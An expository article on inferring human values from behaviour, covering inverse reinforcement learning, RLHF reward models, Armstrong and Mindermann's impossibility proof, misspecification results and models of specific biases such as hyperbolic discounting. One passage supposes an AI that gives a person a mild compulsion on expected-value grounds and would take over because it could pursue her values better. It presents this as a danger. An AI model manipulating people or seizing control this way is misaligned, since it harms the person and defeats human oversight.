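# Inferring What People Want When They Are Neither Perfectly Rational nor Purely Selfish

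## The inference problem and the two assumptions behind it

Preference inference means using what people do to work out what they want. Economists do it to predict how drivers would respond to a new tax, psychologists to explain how one person guesses another's goals, and AI developers to build systems that give answers people like. The result is usually a reward function, which assigns each possible outcome a number representing how much the person wants it. In this literature, those numbers stand for the person's values.

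To infer people's values from their behaviour, an analyst has to assume something about how values turn into choices. The simplest approach is to assume that people choose rationally, apart from some random error, and that they care only about themselves. Real people depart systematically from both assumptions. They keep the default options on forms, give in to temptations they had planned to resist, and routinely give up money for strangers in laboratory games.

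Suppose Ana can either keep $10 or take $6 and have another person, Ben, get $8. She takes the $6. An analyst who assumes that Ana is rational and selfish cannot explain why she gave up $4. She may have made a mistake, she may care about Ben, or the form may have had the giving option already ticked and she left it that way.

### Why infer values instead of copying behaviour

A system meant to act for Ana could skip the inference and imitate her, doing in each situation what she has done before. Imitation works well as long as new situations resemble old ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, describes an experiment in which the situation changed. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by an imitation method failed completely.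 One trained on an inferred reward function developed a crawling gait, because the reward function still specified the goal and the ant could find a new way to reach it.

Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data reveal little about what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust also recount, estimated what Danes want from cars under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A record of past purchases alone could not have supported the claim that citizens would be better off, because that claim requires some estimate of what people want. The computer scientists Andrew Ng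 and Stuart Russell make the general point in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

People also fail to get what they want, and a system that imitates their behaviour will reproduce those failures. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred the preferences of agents that chose imperfectly by their own standards, then computed the behaviour that would best serve those preferences. The computed behaviour served the agents better than their own had. This result depends on a model of how the agents err, which in this case allowed only for random error.

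### Running a model of choice backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward function and searches, by trial and error, for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Both describe the world using states (the situations a person can be in), actions, and the chances that an action leads from one state to another. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ana's problem has one state and two actions and ends at once, so the value of each action is just the reward of its outcome.

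The remaining ingredient is a model of choice. The standard one is the Boltzmann-rational model, also known as softmax or logit, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(option) = e^(β × value of the option) / sum of e^(β × value) over all the options

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

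P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

so only the difference in value matters. Adding $100 to both of Ana's options would change no prediction.

Suppose β is 1 per dollar and Ana is selfish, so she values an outcome only by the money she ends up with. Taking the $6 is then $4 worse than keeping the $10, and the probability that she takes the $6 is 1/(1 + e^4), or about 2%. An analyst who sticks with this model must treat her choice as an unlikely mistake.

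The reward function can also include Ben. Ana's altruism weight, w, is the value she places on a dollar for Ben relative to a dollar for herself. Keeping is still worth 10 to her, and giving is worth 6 + 8w. If w = 0.75, giving is worth 12, which is 2 more than keeping, and the probability that she gives rises to about 88%. Giving is her better option whenever w is above 0.5. A negative weight would represent spite.

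Bayes' rule reverses the calculation so far, inferring values from behaviour instead of predicting behaviour from values. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true. If the analyst starts with even odds between a selfish Ana and an altruistic Ana with a weight of 0.75, a single gift raises the probability of altruism to 98%. An analyst who started at 90% for selfishness would still reach about 84% for altruism. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this procedure to IRL, using a whole space of possible reward functions instead of two.

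The procedure chooses only among the hypotheses the analyst includes. If selfishness is the only one, and β is also estimated from the data, the best available explanation of Ana's gift is β = 0, which means she chose at random, with even odds. That is a poor description of someone who gives ten times out of ten. Random choice would produce such a run about one time in a thousand, whereas an altruism weight of 0.75 gives it a probability of about 28%.

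Many human errors consistently go in the same direction, unlike random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A Boltzmann-rational model fitted to this person's behaviour could predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values. This problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of choice and how people actually choose. More data of the same kind do not fix it, because the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong answer with each cigarette observed.

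### The same formula in the training of AI systems

Developers of chatbots rely on the two-option formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then ask people which of two or more answers is better, and use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In current systems, RLHF is one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks where a computer can check the result.

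The reward model learns its scores by the same backwards reasoning. If it scores one answer 2 points above another, the formula predicts that a rater has an 88% probability of preferring the first, as with the altruistic Ana. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded judgements as well as possible. Statisticians call this use of the formula the Bradley–Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatise on the theory of deep learning, presents Bradley–Terry as a tractable way to get from labels to something a computer can optimise, without claiming that human values really have this shape.

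*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on chatbots. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The paper compares the scores to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The plain formula implies that raters almost never make errors when one option is far better, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer, so the paper assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The same assumption would raise the probability of a gift from a selfish Ana from 2% to about 7%, but the gift would still count as a mistake.

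*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that RLHF developers usually use one fixed β for the noisiness of all the feedback. β is therefore the same whether a rater is tired or fresh, and whether a comparison is easy or confusing. Lambert adds that the way an interface displays the options can affect what people prefer, which is the same problem as Ana's ticked box. And because the reward model gives each answer only one score, that score combines a rater's own taste, a guess about what other users need and a habit of favouring long answers.

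*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the formula not only for comparisons but for any feedback that an analyst can describe as a choice from a set, including demonstrations of a task. As β grows very large, a demonstration implies with certainty that the demonstrated course was at least as good as every alternative. Ana's one gift would then prove that her altruism weight is at least 0.5.

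### Where the two assumptions came from

The assumption that people are rational goes back at least to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without claims about what goes on in their heads. If a person's choices are consistent, an economist can treat them as revealing how the person ranks the options, which is why the approach is called "revealed preference". Consistency does not require selfishness, since someone who gives away half of every pay cheque can be as consistent as a miser. The assumption that people are selfish came mostly from modelling habit, as applied economists filled the reward function with the things they could measure: the person's own income, purchases and time.

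In Daniel McFadden's 1973 account, people always choose what is best for them, but they have reasons the observer cannot see. If those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the observed choices follow the Boltzmann formula. IRL began from a stricter premise. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. The records of real driving used in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did not fit that premise, and the paper describes them as noisy and imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues looked for the distribution over routes that fits the data while assuming as little else as possible, which also leads to an exponential formula. Rawat and Rust report that this approach, applied to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh,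 correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

The formula's randomness can therefore be interpreted in more than one way, and each interpretation explains Ana's gift differently. If the randomness is error, she gave by mistake. On McFadden's interpretation, she had a hidden reason worth at least $4. But the usual version of the model draws new hidden reasons for every choice, so neither interpretation allows for a lasting concern for Ben. A system that relied on the model would keep the $10 for Ana next time.

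Convenience explains much of the formula's success. Rawat and Rust point out that it gives choice probabilities in closed form, while other natural assumptions, such as normally distributed hidden reasons, require heavy computation. Assuming selfishness reduces the information an analyst needs, because a selfish reward function can be estimated just by watching Ana. Estimating w also requires knowing what Ben gets and what Ana believes he gets.

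These shortcuts do little harm for some purposes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumption of selfishness matters little here because few people choose a road for someone else's sake. Rawat and Rust still doubt the premise of rationality in general, remarking that humans are evidently not perfect optimisers if a program can beat all of them at chess. The Boltzmann-rational model also assumes more than its random errors suggest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person who fitted it perfectly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, and only then choose with some noise.

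### Biases sit in the planner, care for others in the reward function

To drop both assumptions, an analyst has to say where each departure from them belongs. It helps to separate the reward function, which represents what a person wants, from the planner, the process that turns those wants into actions. A systematic bias, which pushes in the same direction each time, belongs in the planner. Ana's concern for Ben is an other-regarding preference, a preference about what happens to someone else, so it belongs in the reward function with her self-regarding preferences.

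An AI system acting for Ana needs to tell her biases from her altruism, because it should usually correct the biases and respect the altruism. Suppose a ticked box pulls her towards an option as strongly as an extra $6 would, though she gains nothing from the tick. A selfish Ana will then give with a probability of 88% when the giving option is already ticked, the same probability as for an unbiased Ana with an altruism weight of 0.75.

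| Explanation | Chance she gives, "give" ticked | Chance she gives, "keep" ticked | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, random error only | 2% | 2% | Keep the $10 |
| Altruism weight of 0.75 | 88% | 88% | Take the $6 |
| Selfish, with a pull worth $6 towards the ticked option | 88% | under 0.01% | Keep the $10 |

An AI that mistakes the bias for generosity gives away $4 of Ana's money every time the question comes up. If it mistakes generosity for bias, it keeps the $10, Ben loses $8, and Ana gets an outcome worth $2 less to her than the one she chose. The word "usually" is needed because people sometimes endorse their own habits on reflection, and some other-regarding preferences are spiteful.

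One choice cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both gave it the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them stay the same, and another hundred gifts on the same form would not change them. Some mixtures of the two accounts fit equally well. With β fixed at 1, every combination in which 8w plus the pull in dollars equals 6 predicts the same 88%. For example, with an altruism weight of 0.25 and a pull of $4, Ana cares about Ben but would still be better off keeping the money.

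The analyst can distinguish the table's last two explanations by ticking the other box and watching again, since the altruist will keep giving and the other Ana almost never will. But this test works because the analyst has already assumed that the bias is a fixed pull towards whichever box is ticked, with no other effect. Later formal proofs established that if the planner can take any form, even unlimited observations of behaviour cannot separate it from the reward function.

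## Formal proofs about separating values from biases

Ticking the other box let the analyst distinguish Ana's altruism from her bias only because the analyst already knew what form the bias could take. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyzed the case where the analyst does not know this. They assumed that the analyst has an accurate model of the world and knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

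The remaining task is to split the behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule for turning a reward function into behaviour. The two are compatible if together they produce exactly the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function has a compatible planner, whatever the behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any hypothesis about what a person wants.

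### Three pairs that fit any behaviour

Suppose Ana decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. She takes it if it is already raining and leaves it at home if the sky is clear, even when rain is forecast. On those days she comes home soaked. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry, would rather not carry an umbrella for nothing, and pays too little attention to forecasts.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit Ana's behaviour just as well and would fit any other behaviour too. In the first, Ana wants nothing, and an "indifferent" planner lists what she does. In the second, she earns a point for whatever she does and nothing for anything else, and a "greedy" planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts, so that Ana loses a point for whatever she does and an "anti-greedy" planner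 picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Reversing both parts of the everyday explanation gives a fifth candidate. A helper who acted on Ana's supposed values would do something different under each candidate.

| Explanation | What Ana values | How she chooses | Helper, clear sky but rain forecast | Helper, already raining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Staying dry, carrying nothing needlessly | Sensibly, but ignores forecasts | Takes the umbrella | Takes it |
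| Indifferent planner | Nothing | From a fixed list | Does anything | Does anything |
| Greedy planner | Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Anti-greedy planner | Not doing what she does | Always picks the worst | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Everyday, reversed | Getting wet, carrying things needlessly | Against her own values, and ignores forecasts | Leaves it | Leaves it |

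How badly could the helper do? The usual measure is regret, the value of the best possible plan minus the value of the plan actually followed, both judged by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a related problem. Whatever plan the helper follows, some reward function gives that plan a regret of at least half the largest regret that any plan could have:

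largest regret of this plan ≥ ½ × largest regret of any plan

A single choice between two options shows where the half comes from. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If a helper commits to one option, that option might be worth −1 and the other 1, which gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin would give an average reward of 0 in the same case, so the expected regret is 1, half the maximum, and no other strategy guarantees less. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including bizarre ones. The same limit applies to a helper who does nothing, so it gives no reason to prefer inaction.

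### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Results of this kind usually stop being an obstacle once the analyst can prefer simple hypotheses. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of points, yet scientists still learn from data by favouring the smoother ones. The natural reply to the umbrella table is that the odd explanations are contrived and Occam's razor should remove them.

Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, the most general measure of simplicity they know. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Their argument has four steps.

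1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the behaviour from it by running the planner on the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The degenerate pairs take only a few more instructions than the behaviour. The indifferent pair adds a zero. The greedy pair adds an instruction to award a point when an action matches the behaviour, and a rule for picking the highest score. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum.
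3. Reversing any pair takes little more than two minus signs, so a person's real values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.
4. The everyday explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is.

The first three steps are proofs, given a programming language that can express operations like negation briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details for every bias and every situation. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, which people disagree about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational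 in the Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conclusion depends less on the conjecture than the order of the steps suggests. Even if the conjecture is false, the everyday explanation could be at most slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs, because those pairs are already close to the minimum complexity. The reversal of the everyday explanation would still be about as simple as the explanation itself, so a preference for simplicity would leave a helper unsure whether Ana wants to be dry or wet.

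A more serious objection concerns the choice of complexity measure. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could favor the everyday explanation by designing a language that expresses it in a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. They also try other measures. Counting running time as well as length leaves the indifferent pair as simple as before. The same is true of the other two degenerate pairs if planners are allowed to read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows mixtures that use the indifferent planner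 in some situations and the greedy one in others.

### Normative assumptions

The proof also assumes that the analyst has data only on behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how much this excludes. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he does hold them. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards, which is itself a hard problem.

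Asking Ana whether she likes getting wet does not escape the proof, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. An analyst has to assume that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell the truth. This is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption: an assumption about the planner or the reward function that no observation could establish, and that picks out some explanations as better than others. They connect it to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless some further premise links the two. In Bayesian terms, the assumption enters through the last factor of this sum:

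P(behaviour given values) = sum over planners of P(behaviour given values and planner) × P(planner)

The analyst cannot calculate the left-hand side without first assigning probabilities to the planners. The Boltzmann-rational model assigns all the probability to one type of planner.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so it would be wrong to conclude from the proof that nobody can know what anyone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of these, combined with enough data, would settle the rest. Unlike the analyst in the proof, people can draw on their own experience of wanting things and failing to get them, but to do so they have to assume that others resemble them.

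Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper about learning from comparisons of video clips, had raised the practical side of the problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argued that even with complete data on what a person would do and unlimited computing power, the inference would be hard without a good model of human error. An AI can perform as well as people by predicting and copying them, but to do better than people at getting what they want, it has to identify which of their actions were mistakes. Its model of those mistakes therefore limits how far it can outperform people.

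The danger grows when the AI can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that could push someone into a new pattern of behaviour and is almost sure that this would go against the person's values. Suppose Ana's ordinary life is worth 10 to her, and the AI could give her a mild compulsion that lowers this to 9.95. If the AI assigns a 1% chance to the possibility that she really values satisfying the compulsion, in which case her life with it would be worth 30, then giving it to her has an expected value of about 10.15. This is more than 10, so the AI gives her the compulsion. If Ana is not fully rational, the AI also has a more ordinary reason to take over, since it could pursue her values better than she does.

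### Preferences and beliefs under an assumed model of choice

Economists and most IRL researchers avoid the impossibility proof by fixing the planner in advance, usually to some version of the Boltzmann formula, but a milder ambiguity remains. Rawat and Rust count as unknowns a person's rewards, how much they discount the future, and what they believe each action will lead to. With 10 states and two actions, that makes 211 unknown numbers, 200 of them beliefs, while the behaviour supplies only 10 numbers.

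They also describe a trivial reward function that always fits, which sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose Ana's choices now follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and she takes an umbrella on 73% of cloudy mornings. The trivial reward function gives −0.31 to taking it and −1.31 to leaving it, which reproduces her behaviour exactly. This closely resembles the greedy pair in the umbrella table, which also implies that Ana wants to do what she does.

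The trivial reward function can make wrong predictions when circumstances change. Suppose Ana's true reward is −1 for carrying the umbrella and −4 for getting wet, and half of cloudy mornings turn to rain. Taking the umbrella is then better by 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, which gives the 73%. If she moves to a city where only a tenth of cloudy mornings turn to rain, taking it is worse by 0.6, and she would take it about 35% of the time. The trivial reward function still predicts 73%, because it combines what Ana wants with the weather where she used to live.

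Watching her in both cities solves this problem, because the analyst then has two equations for two unknowns. The solution is a penalty of 4 for getting wet and 1 for carrying the umbrella. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments determine rewards up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on such results with algorithms that choose which environments to observe the expert in, and it guarantees how much data they need to learn rewards that transfer. Both results assume a known model of choice. Without one, the degenerate pairs still fit her behavior in both cities, because the indifferent planner's list can be extended to cover both.

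The calculation also assumed that Ana knows how often it rains. If she believes the chance of rain in the first city is 20%, and getting wet is worse for her than staying dry by 10, taking the umbrella is again better by 1 and she behaves as before. An analyst who knows that the true chance is 50% would conclude that she minds getting wet less than half as much as she does. Economists usually deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It rules out by definition any bias that works through false beliefs, such as overconfidence.

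In settings where the reward is obvious, which are few outside sport, an analyst can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, since a server presumably wants to win. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then use the players' choices of where to serve to infer how the players thought each serve would affect their chances.

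Another common approach is to fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for "stop reading" to zero in a study of serialised fiction. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a new policy. But some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so the ambiguity doesn't affect them.

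### How wrong a model of choice can be

Any fixed model of choice will be wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology, so they expect some misspecification to remain except perhaps in very narrow domains. The practical question is therefore how much error in the model the inference can tolerate.

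Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given exact answers for the standard models. With unlimited data, an analyst with a wrong model of how people choose infers a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under that model. The model is robust to the error if the inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires both reward functions to make the same plans optimal, while the stricter one requires them to rank all possible plans in the same order.

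Assuming perfect rationality fails even the weaker standard, for every kind of misspecification. An analyst who assumes that Ana never errs must conclude that each slip was one of her best options.

The Boltzmann-rational model does much better by the weaker standard. It identifies the right optimal plans as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often, even if the probabilities don't follow the exponential formula. In the earlier example, the selfish Ana is $4 better off keeping the $10. If the ticked box pulls her towards giving as strongly as an extra $2 would, she still keeps the money 88% of the time, and an analyst who doesn't know about the pull correctly concludes that keeping is better for her. If the pull is worth $6, as before, she usually gives, and the analyst wrongly concludes that giving is better for her. The model therefore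 works when biases are weak but fails when they are strong enough to change what a person usually does, as with the habit of a smoker who wants to quit.

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust only to a wrong value of β. Suppose Ana values three lunches at 10, 6 and 0, but some quirk makes her choose the middle one less often than the formula predicts, so the analyst infers values of 10, 1 and 0. The analyst has identified her favourite correctly but would make the wrong choice between the middle lunch and a coin toss between the other two. The coin toss is worth 5 on average, which is less than the middle lunch's true value of 6 but more than its inferred value of 1. An AI needs the full ranking whenever the best option is unavailable or it has to weigh risks on someone's behalf.

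None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate find the result about discount rates surprising, because researchers tend to choose the rate rather arbitrarily. Suppose someone values tomorrow's rewards at half of today's, so she declines to pay 5 now for something that will be worth 8 to her tomorrow. An analyst who assumes she discounts by only 10% a day will conclude that it will be worth less than about 5.6 to her tomorrow.

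These theorems concern what can be guaranteed with unlimited data and a finite number of states. They classify an inferred reward function only as equivalent to the true one or not, so a model that fails the test may still give nearly right answers in most cases. Skalse and Abate suppose that a nearly right discount rate would lead to a similar ranking of plans, but they did not analyse that case.

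### What stays ambiguous when people discount inconsistently

The standard models use exponential discounting, which reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. It is the only form of discounting under which a person's plans never change merely because time has passed. Human choices fit better with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and then levels off.

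*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the later benefit is worth 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ on the three steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile at the outset. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naive" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy the membership.

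Even if an analyst knows that Ana is naive, and knows her β and her exact discounting, no amount of observing her at this gym would reveal whether exercise is good for her. The values just given lead to the same behavior as a second set, in which she enjoys buying memberships (worth 1), exercising itself is worth −1 and the later benefit is worth nothing. Under both sets, buying has a value of 1 to her at the start, and exercising has a value of −1 once she has bought the membership. A naive Ana therefore behaves identically in the two cases. If she weighed all three steps equally, her best choice would be to exercise under the first set, for a total of 13, and to buy the membership and go home under the second.

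Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for each of the three types of person in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps. In these environments, some other reward function explains the person's behaviour equally well but recommends different behaviour under a different form of discounting. This matters for any AI meant to help people carry out their long-term plans, because it would need to know what a more patient version of the person would do.

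The problem arises because the discounting behind Ana's choices differs from the discounting used to advise her. The proof would apply even if she were perfectly consistent, as long as her discount rate differed from the one used in the advice. The theorem covers only a single environment and allows almost any reward function, so an analyst who watched Ana at several gyms with different prices, or who had reason to assume that nobody enjoys buying memberships, might do better. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three types best describes real people.

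### When a biased user looks unbiased

People can also misperceive the results of their choices and then learn the wrong lessons from them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among several options, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives a reward with a fixed probability that the user has to learn. The user holds a range of beliefs about each arm, draws a guess at random from each range, and picks the arm with the highest guess. An AI sees which arms the user picks but not the rewards.

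The simplest bias in the model is a fixed one. The user perceives a real win as a win with probability u, and a real loss as a win with probability v, so that

perceived win rate = u × true win rate + v × (1 − true win rate)

If u = 1 and v = 0.4, the user notices every win but also mistakes 40% of losses for wins. An arm that pays half the time then seems to pay 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. If an unbiased user has an arm that really does pay 70% of the time, and both users start with the same beliefs, they pick their first arm with the same probabilities. For any given arm, both users are equally likely to see a win, so their beliefs change in the same way, and so do their chances of picking each arm next. The same is true in every later round, so no test based on their choices can do better than chance at telling which user is biased, however long the record. In simulations, trained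 classifiers were right about 50% of the time.

The harm from this confusion depends on the bias. If u is greater than v, the ranking of the arms stays the same. For example, arms that pay 20% and 50% of the time seem to pay 52% and 70%, so the user still learns to prefer the better one, but more slowly. An AI that treated these choices as unbiased would recommend the right arm but overestimate how good it is. If u is smaller than v, the ranking is reversed and the user comes to prefer the worst arm. The proof assumes that the AI cannot see the payoffs. In the simulations, an observer who could see them did learn which user was biased, and in real life an AI can often check a price or a medical result.

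Confirmation bias, by contrast, depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more confident users are in an arm, the more likely they are to perceive its losses as wins. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck on an inferior arm forever. In one simulation, users began with high hopes for an arm that paid out 50% of the time, while another paid out 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, about 46% of them were still stuck on the worse arm. It is an open question whether an AI could detect this bias just by watching the user.

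In Biechy and colleagues' setup, the AI can detect confirmation bias by replacing an arm's payoffs with a run of losses. An unbiased user soon gives up on the arm, whereas a user with strong confirmation bias explains the losses away and keeps choosing it. The proof requires the biased user to start out very confident in the arm. In the simulations, the two types of user became clearly distinguishable after 16 rounds if the AI could force the user to keep picking the arm, and after 27 if it could not.

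The same test can fail for a fixed bias, such as that of a user who overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win (v = 0). Both this user and the unbiased one see an imposed loss as a loss, so their choices remain identical. With v = 0.4, the imposed losses do create a difference, because the biased user mistakes 40% of them for wins and the unbiased user mistakes none. Biechy and colleagues do not work out how quickly that difference would show in the users' choices.

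All of this holds for simulated users who learn in one particular way. A real person might keep choosing a failing option out of habit, a taste for risk or a correct belief that the run of losses will end, and one who leaves might just be annoyed. Biechy and colleagues judge that even 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users. They also want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes, so a test on people would have to use genuine counter-evidence, with low stakes and the person's consent.

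## Models of specific biases, compared with how people judge each other

The impossibility proof applies when the planner can take any form. To infer values despite this result, researchers pick a bias that psychologists have documented, write it as a formula with a few adjustable numbers, and build it into the planner. They can then use Bayes' rule to estimate both the strength of the bias and the person's values from the person's behavior. The choice of formula is a normative assumption, so the inferred values depend on it.

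### Rewards that are close in time

Hyperbolic discounting, which appeared in the gym example, has a simple general form. If a reward R arrives after a delay t, its value to the person now is

V = R / (1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. Suppose Ana's k is 1 per day. She takes $10 now over $15 tomorrow, because the $15 is worth only 15/2 = 7.5 to her today. But she prefers $15 in six days (15/7 = 2.14) to $10 in five days (10/6 = 1.67). When the fifth day comes, she will want the $10 after all, a switch that exponential discounting rules out.

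The formula also affects how consistent Ana's choices look. With β at 1 per dollar, she takes the immediate $10 about 92% of the time but picks the distant $15 only 62% of the time, because discounting shrinks the difference in value between distant options. An analyst who ignored this would think she chooses more carelessly when she plans ahead.

The formula does not specify whether Ana foresees that she will switch. If she is naive, she expects to get the $15 but ends up taking the $10. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the switch and might ask a friend to hold the money until the sixth day. Evans and colleagues build this difference into the planner through the delay that a person uses when predicting her own later choices. A naive person predicts that on day five she will still treat the $10 as five days away. A sophisticated person resets the delay to zero because she knows the $10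 will be available immediately that day.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues tested their model on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the cafe but stops to eat at the farther doughnut branch along the way. A simple preference can't explain this, because she could have gone to the nearer branch for a doughnut or kept walking to the cafe. Beth eats at the cafe after taking a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

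In the model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and then −8, the cafe is worth 4 and then 6, and k is 1 per step. The nearer doughnut branch is three steps from the start and the farther one is four. The cafe is six steps away by the short route and eight by the detour.

| Option | Total without discounting | Value at the start | Value at the door of the farther branch |
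|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut, nearer branch | 2 | 0.90 | – |
| Doughnut, farther branch | 2 | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| Cafe, short route | 10 | 1.32 | 2.83 |
| Cafe, detour | 10 | 1.04 | – |

At the start, the short route to the cafe looks best, so a naive person takes it. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth more than twice as much to her as the cafe, so she goes in. A sophisticated person knows that she would give in to the doughnut if she took the short route. She therefore compares the value of the detour (1.04) with that of the nearer doughnut branch (0.90) and takes the detour.

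To make inferences from a person's walk, Evans and colleagues use hypotheses that each describe her in full: how much she values each restaurant, her beliefs about which ones are open, the values of k and β, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of this bias. They start with uniform probabilities over a fixed range for each of these, and a computer works through the combinations.

The main explanations for Alice's walk are that her choices are very random or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a doughnut, since she headed for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. Beth's detour makes sense only if k is large enough that she would give in to the doughnuts if she passed them. If the noodle shop on her route turns out to be closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

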